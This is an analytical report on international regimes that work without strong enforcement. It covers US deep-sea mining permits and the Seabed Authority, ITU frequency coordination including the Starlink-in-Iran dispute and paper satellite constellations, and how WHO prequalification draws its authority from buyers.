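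The US can also issue mining permits under finished rules, which the Authority cannot yet do. NOAA has had regulations for these permits since 1989, while the Authority has been working on its mining code since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines. Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation, a marine conservation group, told Mongabay that governments would not adopt the code in 2026. They still disagree about how to share the proceeds, whether the code covers only nodules, and whether detailed standards must be ready at the same time as the code. Negotiations resume in March 2027.

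According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 46 countries want a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. They argue that too little is known about deep-sea life to judge the damage. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition argues that an Authority unable to regulate exploration is not ready to regulate mining. Neither a moratorium nor a finished code would bind the United States. A moratorium would restrain companies that need the Authority's consent, but it would make the US route more attractive to any company able to take it. Finishing the code quickly would reduce that attraction, at the risk of approving mines on weak evidence.

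The Authority's contracts still have some value even though companies can seek American permits instead. The Metals Company applied to extend one of these contracts and went to court to protect its position, which suggests that it sees value in staying. A contract gives it a second route to mining if the American process fails or a later administration reverses the policy.

### What could still deter mining under a US permit

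A sponsoring state could withdraw its support, as Brazil did from its contractor in 2022. Nauru shows no sign of doing so. It welcomed the extension and told the Council that it wanted to protect its role as a sponsor. A withdrawal would hurt only the group's position at the Authority, because the American subsidiary can apply to NOAA without a sponsor.

The company's business partners look like a better target. Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, has agreed to supply technology for the American project and is due to share the initial costs, which the partners now put at about $300 million. If the Texas plant is not ready in time, The Metals Company may send its nodules to a plant in Japan owned by PAMCO, a metals processor. Switzerland, the Netherlands and Japan all belong to the Convention. Their governments may have to decide whether they can let companies under their jurisdiction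 help mine or process metal whose ownership the Convention does not recognise.

Manufacturers might also avoid metal whose ownership is disputed, and insurers might charge more to cover the cargo or refuse to cover it. This deterrent is unproven, and a buyer in the United States could rely on American law. A clear opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber on members' duty not to recognise claims to such minerals would probably increase the pressure on buyers and insurers elsewhere. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition has suggested asking the Chamber whether the Authority could also blacklist companies involved in illegal mining.

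American courts could also delay the project. On 30 September 2026 the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued over NOAA's certification of the USA-B application, because the agency had not published the relevant documents for public review. Their case rests on the procedures in the 1980 Act, so the court need not decide whether the United States may license mining in international waters. If they win, NOAA may have to repeat part of its review.

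## How radio frequencies and orbits are coordinated, and why most operators comply

The ITU has even fewer penalties than the Seabed Authority. It cannot fine satellite operators, and it has no contracts with them to terminate. Most operators still go through its procedure before they switch on a satellite, mainly because transmitting on another operator's frequency usually ruins their own signal too.

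### From ships to satellites

International radio rules began with shipping. Marconi's company, which dominated ship radio in the early 1900s, told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that carried a rival's equipment. In 1906 governments met in Berlin and signed the first international radiotelegraph convention, which required shore stations to exchange messages with ships whatever make of radio they used. The regulations attached to the convention grew into today's Radio Regulations.

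Later conferences extended the rules as the uses of radio multiplied. In 1927 governments divided the spectrum into bands for particular services, and in 1947 they set up a board to keep an international register of frequencies. After the first satellite was launched in 1957, a conference in 1959 set aside frequencies for space research, and another in 1963 added bands for communication satellites and a procedure for coordinating them. More recently, *ITU Calls for Spectrum Work to Support Lunar Missions* (Jewett, 2026) reported that member states had adopted a resolution strengthening the ITU's role in radio around the Moon.

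ITU member states revise the Radio Regulations every three or four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. Between conferences, the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau processes governments' filings for planned satellite networks. The Radio Regulations Board, a group of 12 experts elected by member states, handles cases that the Bureau cannot settle by applying the rules.

Satellites need coordination partly because good positions are scarce. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, takes one day to circle the Earth and so stays above the same point. A dish on the ground can point at it without moving. There is only one such orbit, and two satellites close together on it that use the same frequencies over the same area will interfere with each other.

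### From a filing to the Register

For most satellite services, the procedure has four steps:

1. A government files. It describes the orbit, the frequencies, the power of the signals and the area they will cover.
2. The Bureau examines the filing and publishes it. It checks that the frequencies lie in bands open to that kind of service and that the signals respect the power limits. It also works out which other governments' systems the new network might affect.
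3. The affected governments negotiate. In practice their operators' engineers do much of the work, and they may agree to lower a signal's power, reshape a beam, split the frequencies or move a satellite slightly. The Bureau can help, but it cannot impose terms.
4. The government notifies the Bureau of the final frequencies. The Bureau checks them again, including whether the negotiations are complete, and enters them in the Master International Frequency Register.

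The Regulations also set deadlines for bringing the frequencies into use, to discourage governments from filing for satellites that nobody intends to build.

The second step has become slow. The Bureau is supposed to publish a request for coordination within four months, but in March 2026 it was taking 14, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The Bureau's director said the time had been falling since May 2025 and he hoped to clear the backlog with more staff.

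A government that misses a publication can lose its chance to object, because some of these procedures treat silence as having no objection. The Board made an unusual allowance for Iran in 2026, when Iran was complaining that the United States and Israel had damaged its telecommunications networks. From 28 February, the Bureau assumed that Iran objected to every filing that might affect it. By July Iran had begun sending its own objections again, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026).

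No. 18.1 of the Radio Regulations requires every private transmitter to have a licence from the government responsible for it, and an entry in the Register does not replace that licence. A satellite internet company therefore needs one government to file for its satellites, and also needs permission in each country where its customers' equipment transmits.

### Who has to give way

In most bands, a newcomer must seek the agreement of governments that filed earlier. Under the ITU's own rules of procedure, filing first does not create a right to an orbital position. The order of filing only determines which government must seek the other's agreement. But the government that has to ask is in the weaker position, so people in the industry commonly describe the system as "first come, first served".

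An earlier filer does not have a complete veto. If negotiations fail, the newcomer's government can insist, and the Bureau may record the frequencies anyway, noting which governments have not agreed. The newcomer may then operate, but if it causes harmful interference to a recorded system whose government did not agree, it must stop the interference immediately. This rule prevents an operator from blocking a rival by exaggerating the risk of interference, and it puts the risk on the newcomer, who may have to reduce the power of a satellite already in orbit.

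The Bureau can also make a favourable finding depend on a promise. In one narrow band used by mobile satellite services, between 1,518 and 1,525 megahertz, the Regulations set very strict power limits over much of the United States. Under a rule the Board approved in July 2026, a system that exceeds those limits can still get a favourable finding if its government promises that the satellite will not transmit in that band whenever it is visible from the protected area, or describes another way of respecting the limits.

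Frequencies can enter the Register even with an unfavourable finding. For example, governments have not yet allocated the frequencies between 275 and 3,000 gigahertz to any service. The Board decided that if a use there does not match the purposes identified in the Regulations, the Bureau will return the notice, but will record it with an unfavourable finding if the government insists. The Register thus contains entries that carry no right to protection. A government that wants an entry can often get one, so it negotiates for the entry's status.

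In other bands, governments have shared out positions in advance. A 1988 plan reserves at least one geostationary position for each member state, with frequencies to serve its own territory, whether or not it has a satellite. Other plans cover satellite broadcasting. The plans keep good positions open for countries that cannot yet afford a satellite, though some positions stay empty as a result. Countries can also use the plans together. Angola has made eight submissions under a special procedure for a group of southern African states, which will eventually choose one position.

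### Why agreements hold without police

A small game shows why operators usually keep to what they have agreed. Suppose that two operators, A and B, want the same orbital slot, and that a second slot nearby is almost as good. An operator that has the better slot to itself earns 3, and one that has the other slot to itself earns 2. If both choose the same slot, their signals interfere and neither earns anything. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

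| | B takes the better slot | B takes the other slot |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the better slot | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A takes the other slot | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose they agree that A gets the better slot. If B breaks the agreement and moves there too, the interference immediately cuts B's payoff from 2 to 0. If A moves to B's slot, A's payoff falls from 3 to 0 in the same way. The same reasoning applies if they agree that B gets the better slot. Neither operator can gain by breaking either agreement alone, so each agreement is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

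The operators still disagree over who gets the better slot, which is worth 3 rather than 2. Without a way to settle this, they might choose at random, as in the game's third equilibrium, where each picks the better slot with probability 3/5. They then collide 13 times out of 25 and average only 1.2 each, less than the 2 an operator would get if it always had the worse slot to itself. Each operator is therefore better off accepting a rule for choosing between the two agreements, even one that favours its rival. Filing order is such a rule. Once A has a firm claim to the better slot, B's best reply is to take the other.

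The political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* centres on this conflict over shares. It argues that states allocating spectrum readily agreed that they needed to coordinate, but fought over which of several workable arrangements to adopt. In Krasner's view, power decided the outcome, because a powerful state could influence who took part, who moved first and what the others stood to gain or lose. Many other scholars at the time treated international institutions as a way to stop states from cheating on agreements that benefit everyone.

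His argument helps explain the planned bands. Countries that already had satellites benefited from first come, first served. Developing countries wanted positions reserved for later, and they had some bargaining power because they had many votes in the ITU and could cause interference if they ignored its rules. They won plans for some bands, but filing order still governs the rest, which shows that an arrangement can be self-enforcing without being fair.

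### When interference is the purpose

In this game, a stable division of the slots depends on both sides losing from a collision. If A instead wants to silence B, and interference is worth 4 to A, then A does best by transmitting wherever B does, and no division is stable. Krasner made a similar point about foreign radio broadcasts. Some governments jammed them to keep them out, so there was no shared interest on which to build an agreement.

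Deliberate jamming is now a large part of the Board's work. Reports of interference with satellite navigation were 14% higher in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier. In 2026 Lithuania told the Board of continued jamming of navigation signals and of "spoofing" (sending false signals that make a receiver miscalculate its position). It also reported interference with mobile networks near its border with Kaliningrad, a Russian territory. Russia did not reply to Lithuania's reports. In 2024 France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden reported interference with satellites, which the operators Eutelsat and SES blamed on Russia, according to Space Intel Report.

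Russia also complained to the Board that somebody in Ukraine had been deliberately disrupting channels on its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025. The Board urged Ukraine to obey the rules against harmful interference, as it urged Russia to do in the Lithuanian case. Two countries at war seem unlikely to change their conduct because of such a request. The ITU Constitution also leaves member states free to run their own military radio installations, although they are supposed to avoid harmful interference as far as possible.

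Some cases end without the Board having to decide who caused the interference. Britain complained of interference with a BBC shortwave frequency, China answered the complaints, and in 2026 both countries monitored the frequency. By July neither could find any interference, and the Board thanked them for cooperating.

Agreements also fail when a violator does not suffer from the interference. If A's transmitter is strong enough to earn 3 from the better frequency even when B is using it, A will break any agreement that assigns A the other frequency. Italy's radio stations, which have long interfered with FM broadcasts in neighbouring countries, may be an example. In July 2026 the Board said it was deeply disappointed by the lack of progress. Italy answered that it wanted a more balanced share of frequencies, the kind of dispute Krasner described. The Board replied that Italy's difficulties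 came from its own decision not to follow a 1984 plan for FM radio. The European Commission has also opened a case against Italy and can ask a court to impose fines, which the ITU cannot do.

### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, shows another limit. Its customers use small dishes, called terminals, that transmit to the satellites. Iran bans the service, but people have smuggled terminals in and use them with accounts registered abroad. Iran complains that the terminals operate without its licence, not that they interfere with anyone's signal. Breaking that rule doesn't make SpaceX's service work any worse, so the company itself loses nothing by letting the breach continue.

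Iran's complaint has been before the Board since March 2023. It is mainly against Norway, which made the relevant Starlink filings for itself and the United States. The Board's decisions up to March 2026 are in ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*.

The Board was cautious at first. When Iran sent measurements to show that a terminal in Iran could connect to the internet, the Board asked how Iran had done the tests and whether the account had an Iranian address. In October 2023 the Board accepted that unauthorised terminals could transmit from Iran and asked Norway and the United States to have them disabled immediately. By the Board's next meeting, SpaceX had disabled the terminals that Iran had identified, but Iran reported that the service still worked.

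The Board relied on the licensing rule in Article 18 of the Radio Regulations and on two conference resolutions. Resolution 22, the more important of the two, allows a terminal to transmit only if the country where it is located has authorised it. The government that filed for the satellites must limit their use to authorised terminals "to the extent practicable". A country that reports unauthorised terminals must do what it can to stop them, and the filing government must cooperate as fully as possible. Resolution 25 deals with public personal communication by satellite.

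Norway and the United States have raised several objections:

| Objection | Raised by | The Board's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 25 covers only frequencies below 3 gigahertz | Norway | Its operative part mentions no frequency range |
| Licences and customer contracts already restrict where people may use terminals | Both | Restrictions on paper are not enough, and unauthorised terminals must stop transmitting |
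| It is not practicable to check the location of every terminal | Both | Users in Iran received a warning in English and Persian, so the system apparently knew where they were |
| Iran has given no evidence that it detected unauthorised terminals | Both | Reliable reports show that many are in use, and the duty to act does not depend on Iran finding them |
| The Board is exceeding its mandate | Both | The ITU Constitution lets it consider matters that the rules of procedure cannot resolve |

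The practical objection looks weak. By November 2025 the Board could point out that Starlink had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 terminals in one area, which matches SpaceX's announcement the month before about suspected scam centres in Myanmar. SpaceX could presumably do the same in Iran.

Norway has a better argument about the text of Resolution 22, which does not explicitly require anyone to locate terminals and switch them off remotely. In July 2025 the Board called this an "implied requirement", and Norway replied that it would not force its satellite operator to act without an explicit one. The Board has accepted that an operator does not have to keep track of terminals licensed in other countries or remove a country from its coverage area. But once a government reports unauthorised use, the Board expects the operator to use whatever means it has. Under Norway's reading,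 the resolution would have little effect in a case like this.

The Board also noted several times that Iran had given no details of its efforts to find the terminals. Iran says that they are too small and its territory too large for it to find them all. Many people outside Iran will be glad that Iranians can use the terminals to get round state control of the internet. But the licensing rule makes no exception for this use, and a government that wanted one would have to persuade the others to add it to the treaty.

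### No power to suspend

The Board's strongest response over three years was to publish the details of Iran's case on a web page. A resolution of the ITU's member states allows a government to request this. The Board twice told Iran in 2024 that publication would be premature, then agreed to it in March 2025. Norway and the United States objected that July, but the Board ordered publication in November.

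At the same November meeting, the Board weakened part of its case against the United States by concluding that a government associated with another's filings has no obligations under the Radio Regulations. It had previously told the United States to comply as a government associated with Norway's filings. In March 2026 the Board found another basis, because the United States had brought into use other satellite frequencies that support Starlink and had duties as the government that filed for them.

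In its clearest finding, also made at the March meeting, the Board concluded that Norway, which had not responded, was in breach of both resolutions and Article 18. But it also concluded that it had no authority to suspend a satellite system's frequency assignments on the grounds that the government that filed for the system had failed to comply with Resolution 22. It could only urge Norway and the United States to act, and include the problem in its report to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, in 2027.

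Iran asked again for a suspension at the meeting that ended on 3 July. Neither Norway nor the United States replied to its latest complaint, and the Board repeated its conclusions. The Board also said it could not apply stricter rules from a resolution on terminals in moving vehicles to this case unless a conference extended them.

At the same July meeting, the Board did remove a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, from the Register. The Bureau had asked China to prove that a satellite was still using the frequencies, and got no answer even after two reminders. A government can therefore lose its place in the Register for not answering questions about whether its satellite is in use, but not for ignoring a finding that its satellites are serving unlicensed terminals.

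Even a power to suspend might not settle the Iranian case. Suspension would weaken Starlink's claim to protection from interference, but the satellites would still work. Other operators would also have reason to avoid Starlink's frequencies, because interference would degrade their own signals too. The threat of suspension would probably matter more to a small operator that depended on neighbouring operators' cooperation.

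### Why Uganda got a different answer

Space Intel Report wrote in January 2026 that Uganda's government got illegal Starlink terminals disabled within 24 hours, while Iran had tried for more than two years without success. The Board also cited shutdowns in several other countries. The technology was the same, so the difference must lie in what SpaceX and the governments behind it wanted. A country that might one day license Starlink can offer the company a market, but Iran has little to offer. The United States treats Iran as an adversary and has no obvious wish to help it cut off its citizens.

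After failing to get Starlink terminals switched off through the ITU, Iran has turned to other methods. On 4 October 2026 it summoned Norway's ambassador and demanded immediate action, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). Later that month Karymova (2026), summarising an Al Jazeera report for the Russian news site Vesti, wrote that people in Iran face six months to two years in prison for using or owning a terminal, and up to five years for importing one. A senior Iranian official said that Iran had disrupted Starlink's communications in January, according to APA's *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target* (2026).

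The 2027 conference already has unauthorised satellite terminals on its agenda. It could make the duty to disable them explicit, or let the Board suspend frequencies when a government ignores it. But these conferences usually decide by consensus, and Norway and the United States, which will both take part, could object.

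## Satellites that exist only on paper, and deadlines for building them

A government can file for a satellite years before anyone has built it, and operators whose governments file later usually have to negotiate with it. An early filing costs little and may prove valuable, so governments and companies have a reason to file for more than they need. People in the industry use the term "paper satellite" for a satellite that exists only as a filing made to hold a place in the queue.

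Around 1990, Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, claimed 16 geostationary positions over the Pacific and planned to rent them to foreign operators. Intelsat, then the main international satellite operator, objected, and Tonga settled for fewer positions. But it had shown that a place in the queue for orbital positions could be worth money even to a country with no satellites to launch.

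### Contracts, fees and a seven-year limit

Governments first tried to make filers show that their satellites were real. Under a resolution from 1997, a government must tell the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau who is building the satellite, who will launch it and when the contracts fall due. Signed contracts are good evidence that a satellite will be built and launched, but governments can supply these details late in the process, so the requirement does little to discourage speculative filings.

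The ITU also began to charge for processing filings. According to ITU minutes published in 2026, the Bureau's director credited these fees with ending an earlier flood of paper geostationary satellites. But he said the fees do not deter the companies now competing to build huge constellations in lower orbits, because those companies can easily afford them. Raising the fees has proved difficult. A working group of the ITU's Council looked for a way to charge for indirect costs as well, but several governments objected to applying the principle that fees should cover the full cost.

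Filings also expire. ITU's circular to governments, *Application of Nos. 11.44/11.44.1 of the Radio Regulations* (2024), explains that the Bureau must cancel the frequencies in a coordination request unless the government brings them into use within seven years and sends the complete details for the Register.

A government can meet that deadline without building the satellite it described. In geostationary orbit, an operator can briefly move an existing satellite to the new position. Space Intel Report, citing the ITU, wrote in January 2023 that operators had used 28% of the geostationary satellites launched since 2015 to register networks at other positions. Advanced Television's *Oman wins ITU permission for a satellite* reports that Oman ordered a small temporary satellite for its position while three manufacturers competed to build the larger one.

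Even after that, a government can lose its entry if it fails to show that a satellite is still operating, as China did with BLMIT-1. The Bureau also compares satellites' actual orbits with the filed ones. Germany reported that its COURIER-3 system had gone out of use in November 2024, when two satellites left orbit. The Bureau noticed that the satellites had been far from their filed orbits since March, and Germany accepted the earlier date. The date matters because an operator normally has three years from then to put a replacement into service.

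### The milestone rule

These rules suited single satellites better than constellations, because a company could bring a planned network of thousands into use by launching one satellite. In 2019 governments agreed on further deadlines, called milestones, for constellations in the main satellite broadband bands. An operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit two years after the seven-year period ends, 50% after five years and all after seven. Hill pointed out in *Weekly Wrap* that an applicant could therefore tie up spectrum for 14 years.

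An operator that misses a milestone does not lose its place in the queue, but it has to shrink its constellation:

- At the first milestone, it may keep up to ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit.
- At the second, it may keep up to twice that number.
- At the third, it may keep only the satellites it has in orbit.

The largest recent test of this rule comes from China. At the end of December 2025, the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation filed for two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each. If the institute leaves everything as late as it can, CTC-1 has this schedule:

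| Deadline | Share due | Satellites due | Launches per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | First satellite | 1 | – |
| December 2034 | 10% | about 9,671 | about 4,800 |
| December 2037 | 50% | 48,357 | about 12,900 |
| December 2039 | 100% | 96,714 | about 24,200 |

SpaceX, which launches far more satellites than anyone else, launched about 2,300 in 2025 and had about 9,357 in low orbit in January 2026. CTC-1 would need more satellites than that to meet its first milestone, and in the last two years of its schedule it would have to launch them at more than ten times SpaceX's 2025 rate. CTC-2 would need as many again.

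Suppose instead that the institute launches 1,000 CTC-1 satellites by December 2034 and then stops. Its filing would shrink to 10,000 satellites, then to 2,000 in 2037 and to 1,000 in 2039. Other operators would have to plan around a network of 96,714 satellites for nine years, then around one of 10,000 for another three.

The penalty does little to discourage exaggeration. Two companies might each intend to build 1,000 satellites, but one files for 1,000 and the other for 100,000. If both have 100 in orbit at the first milestone, 500 at the second and 1,000 at the third, the company that exaggerated misses every target the honest one meets. But each time, the rule lets it keep 1,000 satellites, as many as it intended to build. Apart from any extra fees, it loses nothing by exaggerating, and for nine years it has the option of building something much bigger.

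Rwanda's 2021 filing, Cinnamon-937, is larger than either Chinese one. Hill puts it at 337,320 satellites, none of which Rwanda has launched. Rwanda needs one in use by 2028 and 33,732 in orbit by 2030. If it had only one in orbit by 2030, it could keep a constellation of ten.

In June 2026 Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026), citing the technology site WccfTech, appeared to describe an even larger Chinese application. The figure is probably the total of several years of plans, mistakenly treated as one new application. China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites* counted 50,730 satellites in China's main constellation plans before the December filings, and adding the 193,428 in CTC-1 and CTC-2 gives 244,158.

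### The backlog

Giant filings slow the ITU's work for everyone, because the Bureau has to process every satellite in a filing whether or not anyone will launch it. In March 2026, the Bureau was taking 14 months to publish coordination requests instead of the required four. Its director told the Board that month that one government had filed for 200,000 satellites at the end of 2025 and that another had promised even more. He said the four-month limit would be extremely hard to meet if unrealistic filings continued.

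A hiring freeze had held the Bureau back until March. The backlog had also made the shortage of money worse, because the ITU's accounting rules do not allow it to count a fee as income until it has published the filing. At the end of 2025 it held about 4.2 million Swiss francs that it could not yet spend, and it had not sent invoices for another 3.8 million. The Bureau was recruiting four more professional staff and expected to clear the backlog 9 to 12 months after they started. By July the ITU's Council had decided to strengthen the space department for two years.

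The delay hurts operators that do intend to build. The seven-year period starts when the Bureau receives a filing, so an operator whose filing is published ten months late loses ten months of negotiating and building time. Yvon Henri, a member of the Board, warned that long delays could lead governments and operators to disregard the Radio Regulations.

### When the Board allows more time

The Board can extend the deadline for bringing a satellite into use on two grounds. One is force majeure, meaning an event that the operator could not have controlled, foreseen or avoided and that makes the deadline impossible to meet. The other is a delay caused by another satellite on the same rocket. Several developing countries have asked for extensions on other grounds since 2023, but the Board says it has no authority to grant them until a conference adopts criteria.

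At its meeting in June and July 2026, the Board considered five requests for more time, including one for a constellation milestone. It refused Australia's request and asked the other four governments for more evidence.

Australia asked for two more years for Optus 11, a geostationary satellite that Airbus is building. According to decisions the ITU published in July, Optus ordered the satellite in June 2020 for delivery in May 2023. Delivery has slipped to August 2027, and the satellite would not reach its position until 2029. The rights to its frequencies expire in May 2027 or January 2028, depending on the band. The Board ruled that the delays did not qualify as force majeure, because Optus had knowingly accepted a high risk by choosing a complex satellite with a new, unproven design.

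Optus said that it had considered "all other feasible alternatives", including a simpler satellite, but that none was viable. Forrester (2026), in *ITU denies Australia's request for satellite launch delay*, also reported that software problems with the design had affected at least nine other satellites. That suggests Optus did not cause the delay, but the risk may still have been foreseeable. The Board noted that Australia had given no details of the delays or the alternatives. Optus has arranged for other companies' satellites to keep services going in one band, but has found no substitute for the other bands.

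The Board had refused a similar request in 2025, when Norway asked for more time for GX7, another late Airbus satellite, which Viasat planned to put at 28 degrees. Advanced Television's *Viasat suffers rejection by ITU* (2025) reported that the Board lacked confidence that the satellite would launch in time. The trade journalist de Selding described the Optus decision as part of "a harder line" on extensions.

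The four requests the Board deferred in July show what it wants to see. Thailand blamed a fault found in a similar satellite in March 2026. Italy blamed a factory's destruction, the war in Ukraine and the chip shortage. In both cases the Board accepted that there were elements of force majeure, but asked for proof that the satellites would otherwise have been on time. Oman had already received one extension for its temporary satellite, and the Board asked why it had relied on an unproven vehicle to carry the satellite to its final orbit.

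The fourth deferred request came from Liechtenstein, for a constellation that the British and Spanish company Open Cosmos is now building. The filing's second milestone fell on 10 June 2026, which implies that Liechtenstein filed in June 2014. By 2022 the company behind the filing was Rivada Space Networks, and that year the Board refused Liechtenstein and Rivada a one-year extension, according to SpaceWatch.Global (2022). A year later the Board waived the first milestone, partly because Rivada had secured financing from its parent company and planned to have 144 satellites in orbit by June 2026, according to Via Satellite's *ITU Waives Rivada Constellation Deadline* (2023).

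Rivada did not meet that plan. Liechtenstein's regulator withdrew Rivada's licence in 2024, citing doubts about the company's business plan, and Open Cosmos won the rights in January 2026. *Open Cosmos seeks $200m in fresh cash* (Forrester, 2026) reported that Open Cosmos launched two satellites that month. The company had five months left before the milestone, and the rocket it had in mind for 24 more satellites failed on 12 January.

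Liechtenstein asked for an extension to June 2027 because of the rocket failure. In July the Board said this might be force majeure, but asked for evidence that the satellites would have been ready and an explanation of why the plan had changed since 2023. It extended the deadline at its next meeting, according to the press release *Frist für liechtensteinisches Satelliten-Filing verlängert* (2026). But it also halved the constellation, as de Selding reported on 3 November. The ordinary rule would presumably have cut it much further, because so few satellites were in orbit. The decision set Open Cosmos back, but it let a 2014 filing keep its place after one company had failed to build the constellation.

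Forrester (2026), in *ITU denies Globalstar request for extra time*, reported in July that the ITU had rejected a plea from Globalstar, an American satellite company, based on an earthquake at a satellite factory in L'Aquila, Italy. The report appears to be mistaken, because the Board's agendas for March and July 2026 contain no such request. The earthquake happened in 2009, and the article attributes the decision partly to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator. The FCC refused Globalstar a 16-month extension after the same earthquake (*Order*, 2010), partly because missed payments had already delayed the satellites. Forrester may have mistaken that decision for a new one.

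### Planning or hoarding?

Chinese officials and companies can offer an innocent explanation for the December filings. Cheng and Ma's *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (2026), a China Daily article, describes the filings as part of a national expansion across about 14 constellations, and reports that operators must still pass technical review and launch satellites before they secure any rights. A company that is unsure how many satellites it will need also has a practical reason to file for too many, because it can shrink a filing and keep its date but generally has to join the back of the queue for any satellites it adds later.

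This explanation fits the smaller filings. China Mobile, which received a licence for satellite mobile services in September 2025, filed for constellations of 2,520 and 144 satellites. Shanghai Spacesail, which already has satellites in orbit, filed for 1,296.

It is much harder to believe that all the satellites in CTC-1 and CTC-2 are meant to be launched. Hill reported that the institute had no website and filed for them a day before it was registered as an organisation. One of its partner universities describes their joint work as mostly security for low-altitude airspace, which does not seem to require 193,428 satellites. Zhang Zhilong of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told China Daily that Chinese companies may need five to ten years to match the number of satellites Starlink has launched. Commentators in China have suggested that the filings are meant to secure frequencies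 before competitors do, or to provoke a debate about the ITU's first-come, first-served system, and both explanations seem more likely than a plan to launch every satellite.

American companies have done similar things on a smaller scale. In 2023 SpaceX filed for 29,998 satellites through Tonga, and Hill doubts that the company will ever need all the satellites it has filed for. China has complained at the UN about the share of orbits and frequencies that Starlink occupies. Each side has reason to expect the other to file early and for more than it needs, so each has reason to do the same.

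The milestone rule cannot stop operators from exaggerating their requests, because it limits only what they can keep. Hill suggested market-based fees. A charge for each satellite would at least make exaggeration expensive, but a rich company or a government might still pay it, and a poorer country with a genuine project might be unable to afford it.

Paper satellites do less harm than one might expect from how many there are. A satellite that doesn't exist cannot suffer interference, so a newcomer can often launch without the earlier filer's agreement. But the newcomer may have to give way if part of the earlier constellation is launched in the 2030s, and its investors have to take that risk long before anyone knows how much of that constellation will be built.

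## How WHO prequalification draws its authority from buyers

WHO prequalification is a finding that a health product meets WHO's standards for purchase by UN agencies and other buyers. No treaty requires companies to seek it. A company that skips it gives up a large market, rather than facing the kind of radio interference that leads satellite operators to follow international rules. In 2025, 99 countries received more than 2.8 billion doses of prequalified vaccines, according to WHO's annual report on the programme, *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

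### From advice to a condition of funding

In 1974 WHO launched a programme to immunise children around the world, and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, began buying many more vaccines. According to Rethink Priorities, UNICEF at first screened the vaccines itself where it could or relied on governments' tests. In 1987 WHO agreed to tell UNICEF which vaccines were acceptable.

WHO extended prequalification to medicines in 2001. Cheap generic HIV drugs, mostly from India, had begun to reach the market in the late 1990s, and governments asked WHO to help evaluate them. The new programme covered medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

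WHO was still only giving advice, but that advice gained force when donors made following it a condition of their funding. The most important donor is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for treatment and prevention in about 140 countries. It first set quality requirements for medicines in October 2002, and nearly half of its annual spending goes on health products, according to a Global Fund board paper (2023).

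WHO has also used its influence over manufacturers to pressure governments. Since 2000 it has accepted vaccine applications only from countries whose regulator it considers functional, so a weak regulator keeps all of a country's vaccine makers off WHO's list, however good their factories are. WHO has no such rule for medicines.

### How a generic medicine gets onto the list

Suppose an Indian company wants to sell a generic HIV tablet to donor-funded programmes. It first checks WHO's published invitation, which lists the ingredients, forms and strengths that WHO will consider. If the tablet is not listed, the company cannot apply. A newcomer must also meet WHO's assessors before applying, according to Stahl's *Prequalification Team* (2024), a presentation by the head of medicines assessment. The assessors will review the company's trial plan before the trial starts, which Stahl said most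 regulators do not do.

The company then submits a dossier on how it makes the tablet, how long the tablet keeps, and whether it is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it releases the same drug into the blood at about the same rate. WHO checks the dossier for gaps, and its assessors send the company questions. Inspectors check the factories that make the tablet and its active ingredient, as well as the research firm that ran the bioequivalence study, because a convincing dossier can contain invented data. If a regulator that WHO trusts has recently inspected a site, WHO may review that regulator's findings instead of visiting. Of WHO's 186 inspections in 2025, 50 were such desk reviews. Its inspectors visited 64 sites that make medicines or active ingredients, but only six that run bioequivalence studies.

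If the tablet passes, WHO adds it to the public list and later publishes summaries of the assessment and inspections. According to WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*, WHO and the manufacturer must agree on the text of these summaries, which leave out trade secrets and the inspectors' individual observations. Readers can therefore learn that a factory passed, but not everything the inspectors found.

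The company must keep reporting changes, such as a new manufacturing method. WHO reviewed more than 500 changes to medicines and ingredients in 2025. Under WHO's *Guidelines on the requalification of prequalified dossiers* (2010), the company must also submit a new review of the product's quality after five years, or earlier if WHO asks. WHO requalified 75 medicines in 2025. It can suspend or remove a product at any time.

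### Fees, times and missing refusals

WHO charges $27,500 for a full assessment of a medicine, plus $22,000 for each year on the list and $3,300 for each major change. A company that pays five annual fees therefore pays $137,500 in total, excluding fees for major changes. If a strict national regulator has already approved the medicine, WHO charges $6,600 for a shorter, "abridged" assessment and then $5,500 a year.

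In 2025, a full assessment of a medicine took a median of 473 days. WHO's own work took a median of 175 days, so most of the wait is usually the time the manufacturer spends answering questions and fixing problems. The abridged route can be much faster. WHO used it to list the first lenacapavir products, which prevent HIV infection, in 36 days.

The number of products that WHO adds to its lists varies a good deal from year to year:

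| Products prequalified | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished medicines | 46 | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| Active ingredients | 13 | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| Vaccines | 7 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Diagnostic tests | 5 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Mosquito nets, insecticides and similar products | 4 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Vaccine fridges, syringes and similar devices | 37 | 22 | 21 | 50 |

The number of failed applications is much harder to find. WHO's performance indicators cover listings and speed, but not refusals or withdrawals. Health Policy Watch reported a complaint that outsiders cannot judge the programme's efficiency because WHO does not publish how many applications it receives and reviews each year.

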